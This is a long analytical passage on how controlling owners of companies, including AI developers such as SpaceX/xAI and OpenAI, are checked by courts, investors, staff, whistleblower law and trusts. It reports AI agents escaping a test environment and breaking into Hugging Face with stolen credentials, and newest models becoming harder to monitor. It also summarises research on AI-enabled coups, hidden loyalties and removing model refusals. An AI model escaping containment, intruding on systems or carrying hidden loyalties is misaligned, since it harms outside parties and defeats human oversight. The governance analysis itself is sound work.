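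Tesla announced on 17 April 2024 that it planned to move to Texas and adopt a rule requiring derivative suits to be brought in Texas courts. The last of the suits reached the Delaware court on 13 June, hours before holders of 63% of Tesla's shares approved the move and the rule. Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed the suits on 13 April 2026 in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026). She declined to weigh whether Texas law was worse for shareholders, since they had chosen it themselves. David had taken over the cases only days earlier. McCormick, whom lawyers for Musk and Tesla had accused of bias, had reassigned them by drawing Scrabble tiles from a bag, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026).

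The investors appealed in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). Unless the Delaware Supreme Court revives the suits, the investors will have to start again in Texas, where they may face the 3% threshold. Rhode Island's fund could not meet that threshold even if it put its entire portfolio into Tesla. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) describes Texas as "jury-rigged to kill shareholder suits in the cradle".

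On 16 January 2026, Tesla agreed to buy about $2 billion of xAI's preferred shares, on what it called market terms consistent with those other investors had accepted (Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026)). SpaceX bought xAI 17 days later. If investors with no connection to Musk paid the same price, that is good evidence that Tesla did not overpay. But even a fair price would not resolve the complaint that Tesla should have owned the business from the start, and so should not have had to pay for part of it.

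The Tesla case also shows that shareholders can vote away a check that protects them. Many may have done so because they admired Musk or disliked the ruling on his pay. An owner with most of the votes can usually decide alone to move a company's legal home to another state, and Delaware's courts have done little to prevent this. *Delaware Court of Chancery and Delaware Supreme Court Top 10 Cases* (Manwaring, Carroll and Lagoumis, 2026) discusses a 2025 ruling that a controlling owner did not gain a material special benefit from a move to Nevada, although shareholders argued that it would protect him from future lawsuits.

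### Delaware's choices

De Fontenay argues that Delaware had no good option. If it kept its strict rules, companies with controlling owners could move to another state, go private or stay private. Public investors couldn't invest in the private companies, and everyone would lose the information that listed companies must publish. If Delaware relaxed its rules, owners could take more from the companies they controlled, then threaten to leave again unless the state relaxed the rules further.

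She traces the problem to changes in finance. Since the 1980s, the United States has made it much easier for companies to raise unlimited money privately. Founders who can raise this money can bargain for control, as Aggarwal and colleagues found, and don't have to take their companies public unless the terms suit them. SpaceX, which stayed private for more than two decades, fits this account well.

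De Fontenay also sees a drawback in strict review. An ordinary board can usually act without much fear of a lawsuit, but a clever lawyer can present almost any decision at a controlled company as a favour to its owner. Her example is Facebook's abandoned plan for non-voting shares, which cost about $90 million in legal fees. The example is less convincing than it looks, since the plan really did favour Zuckerberg, but shareholders still indirectly paid those fees.

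Tian defends SB 21 as a way to make the law predictable. He argues that if independent directors with the power to refuse a deal approve it, the company should not have to defend it at trial. Supporters of the Texas threshold can point to the Tesla pay case, in which a suit by Tornetta, who held nine shares, nearly earned his lawyers $345 million. But a minimum stake of, say, $1 million would have excluded Tornetta without excluding large pension funds. Almost no one except Musk and the biggest fund managers meets a 3% threshold at Tesla.

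It is unclear whether SB 21 has kept companies in Delaware. Law360's *Dell Shareholders Approve Legal Move To Texas* reports that Dell's shareholders approved the move in June 2026. The Delaware Supreme Court had upheld the law four months earlier. Other companies may have stayed because of the law, but staying attracts less attention than leaving.

De Fontenay doubts that investors could replace these legal duties with contracts. Nobody can list in advance every way an owner might take advantage of a company, and even experienced private investors fail to prevent abuse. Adam Neumann, founder of the office-rental company WeWork, reportedly took out at least $700 million through share sales and loans before its planned listing failed.

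### A vote the owner cannot avoid

Under SB 21, an owner can choose a committee instead of a minority vote, or use neither and defend the price in court. Israel provides evidence about a vote that owners could not avoid. Many listed Israeli companies have a controlling owner, who may also draw a salary as an executive or employ relatives.

In 2011, Israel raised the share of minority shareholders' votes needed to approve a pay package for a controlling owner or the owner's relative from a third of those cast to a majority. It also required companies to hold a new vote at least every three years. A package could still pass without that majority if its opponents held no more than 2% of the company's votes.

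In a 2020 paper on minority veto rights, Jesse Fried, Ehud Kamar and Yishay Yafeh found that the reform held down the pay of controlling owners and their relatives. Some gave up their jobs or worked for very little, in circumstances that suggested minority shareholders would have rejected their pay. This is better evidence than a count of rejected pay packages because it includes owners who backed down before a vote. It also comes from a change in the law that applied to companies whether or not their owners wanted it.

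Pay is easy for shareholders to understand, though, and an owner who gives up a salary may take the money in a less visible way. The Israeli results also don't mean that minority shareholders will always use a veto, and a compulsory vote limits an owner only when they disagree with him. Musk's 2018 pay plan won about 73% of the votes cast by Tesla's other shareholders, and it won again in 2024 after they had the chance to read a judge's detailed criticism of it.

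### An unsafe release

Suppose the same owner orders the laboratory to release a model that its safety team considers dangerous, and he has no other business that would benefit. If the release adds $10 billion to the laboratory's value, he gains $4 billion and the minority shareholders gain $6 billion. If it costs the laboratory $10 billion, they share the loss in the same proportions. He has taken nothing from the minority, so he does not need a committee, a minority vote or proof of fairness.

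The business judgment rule described earlier would normally protect this decision, and courts have sensible reasons for it. Judges know less than managers about the business and see the decision only after it has gone wrong, when the risk looks more obvious. Directors who had to pay for every failed decision would avoid risks that most shareholders want them to take. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they may prefer each company to take risks.

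These reasons are much weaker when the loss falls on people outside the company. Someone harmed by a model cannot spread that risk over many AI developers, and never agreed to bear it. But a derivative suit enforces duties to the company, and only a shareholder can bring one. The shareholder must usually ask the board to sue first, or show that too many directors could not consider the request fairly. If releasing the model was profitable, the company may have no loss to recover.

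A private benefit could bring back fairness review. For example, the owner might rush out a model because his car company wants to use it. A court could then examine whether the car company paid enough and who negotiated for the laboratory. But it would still be judging the bargain between the two companies, so a properly negotiated deal at a fair price could pass even though the model was dangerous.

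### The duty to oversee compliance

Delaware's Caremark doctrine comes closer to addressing safety. It requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for keeping them informed about whether the company is obeying the law, and not to knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. The doctrine is named after a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. The judge in that case called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

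Bad faith is hard to prove. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court made oversight part of the duty of loyalty, so a company's charter cannot excuse a breach. But shareholders must show that the directors knew they were failing their duty. The bank in that case had paid $50 million in penalties over weak controls on money laundering. The directors still won, because the bank had a reporting system and they had not knowingly ignored its failures.

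Two later cases strengthened the duty where a product could kill people. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people in 2015, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed because the board seemed to have had no system for monitoring food safety. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a court let a similar claim proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. By analogy, an AI developer's directors would risk similar suits if they never received reports on whether its models met legal safety requirements.

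A board can avoid most of this risk by creating a safety committee, reading its reports and responding to signs of illegality. These steps would at least inform the board, and might give a worried safety team a way to reach directors without going through the chief executive, but they would not oblige the directors to delay a model just because the team thought it dangerous. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on risky mortgages, the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to spot an excessive business risk.

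The doctrine therefore depends heavily on what other laws require. If a statute forbids the release of a model that has failed a certain test, directors cannot knowingly approve the release, even if the profits would exceed the fine. If no law covers the danger, directors may have nothing to comply with. Claims also usually come only after the harm has occurred.

The Tesla suits included such claims. Rhode Island's fund accused the directors of failing to monitor compliance with Tesla's code of ethics and with a settlement restricting Musk's posts about the company. The Delaware court turned those claims away without deciding them. SpaceX shareholders with a similar complaint would have to meet the 3% threshold and then, under the Texas statute, prove something like a knowing violation of the law.

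## When the owner needs others to cooperate

A controlling owner with little to fear from lawsuits still needs money and people. Investors can refuse to provide more money, and employees can leave or report the company to the authorities. Directors can also use the board's powers against the owner who chose them.

### Investors at Uber and WeWork

Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber in June 2017, after a group of investors demanded new leadership. The venture capital firm Benchmark reportedly led the group, according to IBTimes UK's *Major Uber investor sues Travis Kalanick for 'selfish' fraud*. By then, Uber had been through months of scandal, including an investigation into sexism.

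Kalanick held Class B shares with ten votes each, but he had only 16% of Uber's votes and about 10% of its stock. Benchmark had 20% of the votes and 13% of the stock, according to a Courthouse News report on Benchmark's later lawsuit. Kalanick's power came largely from allies and from a change to the board. In June 2016, Uber enlarged the board from eight voting seats to 11 and gave him the sole right to fill the new ones, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

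His resignation did not cancel that right. He lost the board seat reserved for the chief executive, then appointed himself to one of the three others. Benchmark sued in August to remove him, alleging that he had tricked it into agreeing to the extra seats. Fortune (2017) reported that he called the suit "a fabrication" and accused Benchmark of exploiting his mother's death, and that another investor, Shervin Pishevar, attacked Benchmark for leaking confidential information.

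Uber lost about $2.8 billion in 2016 but still had billions in cash, so its investors could not have shut it down within weeks. But they could make its next fundraising and its planned stock-market listing much harder. The dispute ended in January 2018, when new investors led by the Japanese company SoftBank bought a large stake, Uber moved to one vote per share, and Benchmark dropped its suit. Kalanick sold nearly a third of his shares for about $1.4 billion.

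Adam Neumann's position at WeWork was stronger. Under the company's August 2019 prospectus, his shares carried 20 votes each and more than half of all votes (Fortune (2019)). But WeWork was losing money quickly, and banks had agreed to lend it $6 billion only if its stock market listing raised at least $3 billion. SoftBank had invested in January at a valuation of $47 billion. By mid-September, people close to the company expected the listing to value it at as little as $15 billion, and its two lead banks had doubts about going ahead (Fortune (2019)).

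WeWork then cut Neumann's shares to ten votes each and gave the board the power to remove him as chief executive, according to Axios' *WeWork reins in CEO to save IPO* (2019). Ten votes per share can still give an owner a majority of the votes with less than a tenth of the equity. A board's power to remove a chief executive is also of limited use if the chief executive can replace the directors. Amy Borrus of the Council of Institutional Investors told Fortune (2019) that the changes did not "change the essential control problem".

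Investors still refused to buy. Neumann resigned as chief executive on 24 September and accepted a cut to three votes per share, which ended his voting majority. WeWork withdrew the listing six days later. SoftBank then rescued the company in return for about 80% of it.

Neumann's exit package was worth up to $1.2 billion, plus a loan to repay a credit line, according to As You Sow's *Adam Neumann’s billion-dollar exit package from WeWork* (2019). IB Interview Questions' *WeWork's $47 Billion IPO Collapse in Six Weeks* gives $1.7 billion, which probably includes the loan, since his credit line was for $500 million. Governance experts told the Daily Herald that the package was largely about control. SoftBank later backed out of part of the deal, and Neumann settled for less in 2021.

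In both cases investors removed a founder they could not simply vote out. But they had tolerated the founders' extra votes while the companies were growing, and they acted once their own money was at risk. WeWork also had only weeks to find cash.

### What directors may do

Conrad Black was the controlling owner, chief executive and chairman of Hollinger International, which published the *Chicago Sun-Times* and London's *Daily Telegraph*. In May 2003 a large shareholder demanded an investigation into payments of more than $70 million to Black and others, according to the Delaware Supreme Court. That November he agreed to step down as chief executive and to support the board's search for buyers. He then secretly negotiated to sell his holding company, and with it control of Hollinger, to the Barclay brothers, two British businessmen.

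The directors prepared a rights plan, or "poison pill". This lets every shareholder except an unwanted buyer purchase new shares at a discount, which makes the buyer's stake much less valuable. Before the directors could adopt the plan, Black used his votes to change the company's bylaws, taking away most of the board's authority to adopt it, as Potter Anderson's *A Note of Caution* describes.

The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled against Black in 2004. The new bylaws were valid under the statute, but the court struck them down as unfair because they were meant to disable an independent committee and did so. It upheld the rights plan and blocked the sale to the Barclays. Delaware Litigation (2005) notes that Black had also used confidential company information for his own ends, and that the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in April 2005.

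A Delaware court can therefore cancel an owner's otherwise legal use of votes, and a board can use a poison pill to stop an owner from selling control. But Black had broken an agreement he signed, and the judges did not change the rule that an owner is normally free to sell shares or vote selfishly.

The directors of the broadcaster CBS tried something bolder in 2018. Shari Redstone controlled about 79.6% of CBS's votes through her family's company, National Amusements, which owned only 10.3% of the equity. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, another company she controlled. On 13 May a committee of independent directors decided the merger would be bad for the other shareholders. It feared she would replace directors to force the deal through.

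The committee proposed giving all shareholders, including those with non-voting stock, new voting shares as a dividend. This would have left everyone's equity unchanged but cut National Amusements' share of the votes from about 80% to 17%. The committee asked the court to stop Redstone from interfering until the board had voted.

About an hour before the hearing, Redstone's company, National Amusements, told the court that it had changed CBS's bylaws. A dividend would now need the approval of 90% of the directors at two meetings at least 20 business days apart. That meant 13 of the 14 directors, so the three whom National Amusements had chosen could block a dividend.

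In *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al.* (2018), Chancellor Andre Bouchard of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused the directors' request. He accepted that they had an arguable case against Redstone, partly because CBS had told investors for years that independent directors would govern it. He also cited *Mendel v. Carroll*, which left open the possibility that a board could dilute an owner who was threatening to exploit the minority in breach of fiduciary duty. But another precedent gave controlling owners the right to act first to protect their control. If Redstone abused that right, the court could undo the damage afterwards.

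So a Delaware board may try to dilute a controlling owner in an extreme case, but it cannot count on a court to restrain the owner while the board votes. The CBS board approved the dividend anyway, subject to the court's later approval. The case settled that September before any judge decided whether the dividend was valid. National Amusements kept its votes and promised not to propose the merger for two years. CBS and Viacom merged in December 2019, after both boards agreed.

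A similar attempt would be even harder at SpaceX, because Musk can remove directors immediately and Texas courts don't have to follow Delaware's rulings. Both Delaware cases also concerned harm to shareholders. A board that diluted an owner to prevent an unsafe release would have to explain what duty he was breaching. As with derivative suits, its best answer would probably be that the release would be illegal.

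Earlier promises helped the directors in both cases. Black had signed a contract, and CBS had repeated its commitment to independent governance in its filings every year. If an AI developer made equally specific public promises, such as requiring a safety committee to approve each release, its directors might have a better argument against an owner who overrode the committee. Vague statements about responsibility would probably not help.

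### Staff who can refuse or report

AI researchers are scarce and can usually find work at a competitor. This gives them power that most employees lack, though they don't always use it to push for caution. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, which weakened the board's attempt to control him. Many employees also hold shares, so they gain when the company grows.

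A smaller number of employees can act as a check by telling outsiders what the company is doing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier developer. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

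A developer may not punish such an employee for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

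The law does not protect disclosures to journalists, academics or outside safety organisations. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, allows employees to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public faces imminent danger. But most staff of American developers work outside the EU.

Neither law lets an employee block the owner's decisions. An engineer can report that a model is dangerous, but the owner can still release it the next day unless a regulator has the power to intervene and uses it quickly.

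### The October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the company's own investigation.

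OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says that OpenAI suspected leaks of model designs, and that an OpenAI engineer had recently been arrested for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. The company therefore had grounds to worry about security.

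Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He said the company told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

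Jasmine Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models "monitorable", meaning people can follow a model's written reasoning and spot signs of trouble. The letter says he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details from what he shared. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's new model designs to the news site The Information.

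*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations. The two accounts are at least partly compatible. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer, and disappearing messages could reflect either concealment or ordinary caution. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the punishment was fair without the details.

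The dismissals may discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right about the rules. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people they used to work with had become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Clear rules would help the company too, since it could enforce them without appearing to punish criticism.

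SB 53 would probably not have protected conversations with METR or Redwood, because neither is a public authority. This gap is serious because outside evaluators get much of their information from employees, and employees who are unsure what is allowed have good reason to say less. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

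On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information. Their letter, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), cites a report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI later paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. If the report is accurate, the warning did not change the company's plans before the break-in, but outsiders could later use it to judge those plans.

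### If AI can do the work

Staff can restrain an owner only while the owner needs them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) considers what happens when that need disappears. The paper is mainly about the risk that a small group could seize control of a state, but part of its argument applies directly to an AI developer.

People who tried to seize power in the past needed soldiers, officials and others to carry out their orders, and if enough of them refused, the attempt could fail. Advanced AI could do this work instead, so a person whom the systems obey would no longer have to persuade or pay many others. The head of an AI company could also use AI systems, instead of human engineers who might object or report it, to build a hidden loyalty into later models. If the company keeps its best model to itself, its leaders could have far better advice on strategy,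 persuasion and hacking than anyone trying to stop them.

Staff could lose most of their power even if the owner still needed some of them. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 technical employees and needs 1,000 of them to build a new model. If only 600 are willing to work on a version that the others consider dangerous, the project stalls. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the work, the owner needs only 100 people and can choose them from the 600. Each of those 100 might be harder to replace, but the owner can select them for loyalty.

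AI has not fully replaced staff at frontier developers. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used its model Claude in about 60% of their work. Most said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, and the share of work that staff can hand over has probably risen since then. But people still choose many of the projects, check results and take responsibility for decisions. OpenAI relied on human staff to investigate the Hugging Face break-in and to find out why its newest models had become harder to monitor.

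The number of people who must agree to a risky project may already be falling, though owners cannot yet do without them. Staff can still act collectively. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", and Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. The petition may have made that endorsement easier, though competitors' positions and the July break-in could have mattered as much.

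Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, and have independent groups test whether the models refuse. They also propose that auditors examine models, training data and code for secret loyalties. They want security strong enough to prevent anyone, including senior staff, from tampering with a model or using a version without its safeguards. They say developers should also tell outsiders what their models can do and how they are using their computing power, and should share access to the best models so that no small group has a monopoly on them.

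A model that refuses an illegal order could partly replace an employee who would have refused it. But an owner who controls training can try to remove the refusal, and may need only a few engineers or another AI system to do it. Most of these safeguards also depend on the developer, so the owner could weaken them. The proposed remedy is for governments to require the safeguards and supervise developers more closely. Sharing powerful models also increases the number of people who could misuse them.

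Staff could insist now on outside audits and shared control over training, while a developer still depends on them. They would have much less bargaining power after AI had taken over their jobs.

### Money and computing power

Automation makes a developer less dependent on staff but more dependent on computing power, which costs far more than most companies can pay from their own revenue. The need for outside funding should give investors the kind of influence they had at WeWork, but they may use it to demand faster development.

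Suppose a developer has $10 billion in cash, annual revenue of $36 billion and annual costs of $40 billion, including $30 billion for computing power that it must pay for even if it doesn't use it. It loses $4 billion a year, so its cash lasts two and a half years. Now suppose that delaying a new model for safety reasons reduces revenue by a third. The annual loss rises to $16 billion, and the cash lasts seven and a half months. The owner still has enough votes to continue the delay but must soon ask investors for money, and they may insist that the model be released.

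Investors' demands can also weaken other checks. In 2025 SoftBank reserved the right to sharply reduce its planned investment in OpenAI if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. The restructuring was meant to give investors more conventional rights in a company controlled by a nonprofit. Lenders can also set conditions, but these mainly protect repayment, as the conditions set by Tesla's lenders do.

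Suppliers of computing power have a similar conflict. Only a handful of companies design the most advanced chips or rent out large data centres, so one of them could delay the start of a training run by refusing to supply it, which no minority shareholder can do. But suppliers earn more when developers train more, and several have invested in their customers. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic and own shares in it, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. A supplier that cut off a customer over safety would lose revenue and reduce the value of any shares it owned in that customer, and the customer might find another supplier.

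Owners also differ in how much they need outsiders. Google, Meta and SpaceX can fund AI from their other businesses. Google also designs its own AI chips, while Meta and SpaceX still buy theirs from others. OpenAI and Anthropic rely much more on outside capital and rented data centres. Investors and suppliers therefore have more influence over OpenAI and Anthropic, which a nonprofit and a trust respectively are supposed to guide, than over the companies whose founders can outvote all other shareholders.

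Investors can still restrain an owner after a scandal. Uber's investors turned against Kalanick partly because his conduct threatened the company's value, and a serious AI accident could threaten a developer's value through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Investors who expect those costs have a financial reason to ask for safety work in advance. But they have little reason to pay to prevent harm for which the developer would never owe compensation, and they can also protect themselves by investing in several competing developers.

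## Trusts and foundations as owners

Investors and suppliers have mixed incentives to restrain an AI developer. A founder can instead hand control to a body that must serve a stated purpose. Foundations have controlled large companies this way for decades, mostly in northern Europe. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's gave some of the same power to a board that owned no shares, and its former directors are still in court over that power.

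### Purpose trusts and industrial foundations

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue if the trustees misuse its property. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so somebody else must be able to enforce its terms. Delaware law lets the trust document name an enforcer, and the Court of Chancery can appoint one if the document doesn't. State attorneys general supervise charitable trusts, but a purpose trust that controls a business is often not charitable. In that case, no public official is responsible for checking that the trustees follow the trust's purpose.

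The founder settles most other questions when writing the trust document. The document may let trustees choose their own successors, or give that choice to the founder, the company or an outside committee. It can also specify who may amend the terms. A founder who keeps that power can change the trust's constraints whenever they become inconvenient. If nobody can amend the terms, the trustees may be stuck with ones that no longer make sense, and Delaware allows a trust that holds shares to last forever.

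If a trust holds a golden share with a veto over model releases, the trustees can sue the company for ignoring a veto. But if the trustees approve every release without reading the safety reports, an employee who objects normally has no right to sue them. The trust's enforcer has that right, but may be a friend of the founder.

Danish law gives the state a larger role. An industrial foundation is a legal entity with no owners or members that controls one or more businesses. The founder gives it the shares permanently, and its board follows a charter and usually chooses its own new members. The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, supervises these foundations and can remove board members for serious failings. A board needs official approval to change the charter, and the founder and close relatives cannot hold a majority of the board's seats without permission.

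The agency checks whether a foundation obeys the law and its charter, but leaves business judgement to the board. If a charter said only that an AI developer should benefit humanity, the agency would have little to enforce.

### The deal at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to campaign for social causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, which attracted buyers. The consumer goods company Unilever bought all the shares in 2000. To win the deal, it agreed to share power with an independent board.

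The board had 11 seats, and Unilever filled two of them. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one of them only if a majority of them asked. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe how the agreement divided the decisions:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Appointing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two board members |
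| Finance and operations | Unilever and the chief executive |
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| Use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board could block uses it reasonably judged harmful to the brand |
| Corporate giving | The board |

Unilever could not replace most of Ben & Jerry's board even though it owned every share of the company, whereas Musk can dismiss SpaceX's other directors in a day. But the Ben & Jerry's board had no staff of its own, because every employee ultimately answered to the chief executive. It was also unclear who had authority over decisions that affected both money and the social mission, as many do.

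The board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for two decades. The board says it objected in 2008 to a plan to close the company's factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept the factory open. If that account is right, people with no financial stake changed an ordinary business decision by the company's sole owner.

### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence in Israel and the territories it controls since the late 1980s. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to stop sales in those territories. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Zinger could not stop selling only in the settlements, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers on the basis of location.

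On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board had not agreed to this and told NBC so.

At least six US states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, under laws against boycotts of Israel. New York's state fund alone held $111 million of Unilever's shares. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the Israeli business, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. His licence would have expired six months later, but the settlement let him sell the ice cream indefinitely.

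The board sued Unilever in July 2022. Early in the case, a judge refused to halt the transfer. The two sides settled in December, so no court decided whether Unilever had the right to make the transfer. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups with Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably refuse. A later amendment added $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

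This agreement soon produced new disputes. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, claiming Unilever had blocked its statements about Gaza. The board later added claims that Unilever had suppressed criticism of Donald Trump and forced out a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

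### Too much power, or a broken promise

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's to develop a general theory of mission guardians. A company appoints guardians because it does not trust directors chosen by investors to put society's interests first. But benefit to society is harder to measure than profit, so the company cannot reward guardians for achieving it. Investors cannot replace the guardians either, so Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals".

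Most critics expect guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all want growth. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. They say the guardians at Ben & Jerry's cost Unilever's investors billions of dollars and made permanent the sales they wanted to stop. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and think OpenAI's directors also caused it when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

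The evidence on investors' losses is weaker than this suggests. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company also reported disappointing results, and press coverage linked the fall to rising commodity prices. Its chief executive announced his retirement more than a year later, after a failed takeover attempt and the arrival of an activist investor. The pension funds' sales are better evidence of harm, because the states acted in response to the boycott. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes.

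The board's failure to achieve its aim is harder to deny, but Unilever may be to blame. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed by Ben & Jerry's Foundation and the former directors, argues that Unilever acquired the company by promising permanent independence and then broke that promise. It quotes Unilever's former chief counsel: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." On this reading, the sales continued because Unilever overrode a legitimate check.

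Much depends on whether the licence fell within the board's remit. Fried and Reiter say that the social mission covered matters such as sustainable farming and opposition to growth hormones, and that the company's articles required it to be "nonpartisan". The former directors reply that Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on the Gulf War and Cold War military spending before the sale. The articles also refer to eliminating injustice in "international communities", so both sides can cite them.

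Even if the board was right, it could refuse to renew a licence but could not stop Unilever from giving the business away. A trust at an AI developer would have the same problem if it could veto a model's release but not the sale of its weights to a company that would release it.

### How the owner replaced the guardians

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands into a new company, Magnum, and kept just under 20% of it. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors left rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight board members had gone by late January, and that the two who remained both had links to Magnum or Unilever.

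Only months earlier, van den Hoek (2025) had concluded in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* that the board's right to choose its own members protected the social mission far better than Unilever's other promises did. That right lasted 25 years, but Magnum got around it with a general rule about who could serve, without asking the directors to remove anyone. Van den Hoek also advised founders who care about a social purpose to keep ownership and control themselves, and that broader advice has held up better.

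The owner also controlled the funding of the separate Ben & Jerry's Foundation. The foundation had been receiving about $5 million a year from the company, but its funding stopped in 2025 after it resisted an audit. It will suspend its work on 31 December 2026 unless it wins in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026).

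On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that the independent directors had only the powers listed in the 2000 agreement, which did not include suing on the company's behalf. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes him as saying these limits were "in tension with" the board's authority over parts of the business. The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over payments they say Unilever missed. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

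Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors with experience in areas such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza (2026), *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen says the company appointed them improperly, while its spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman (2026), *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors may prove independent in practice, but they know their predecessors lost their seats after a long fight with the owner.

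### Novo Nordisk, Hershey and Patagonia

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, through a holding company. The foundation has about 77% of the votes and 28% of the capital, mainly because its A shares carry ten times as many votes as the publicly traded B shares. This wedge between votes and capital, about 49 percentage points, is larger than Musk's at SpaceX. The foundation's charter forbids it to sell the A shares.

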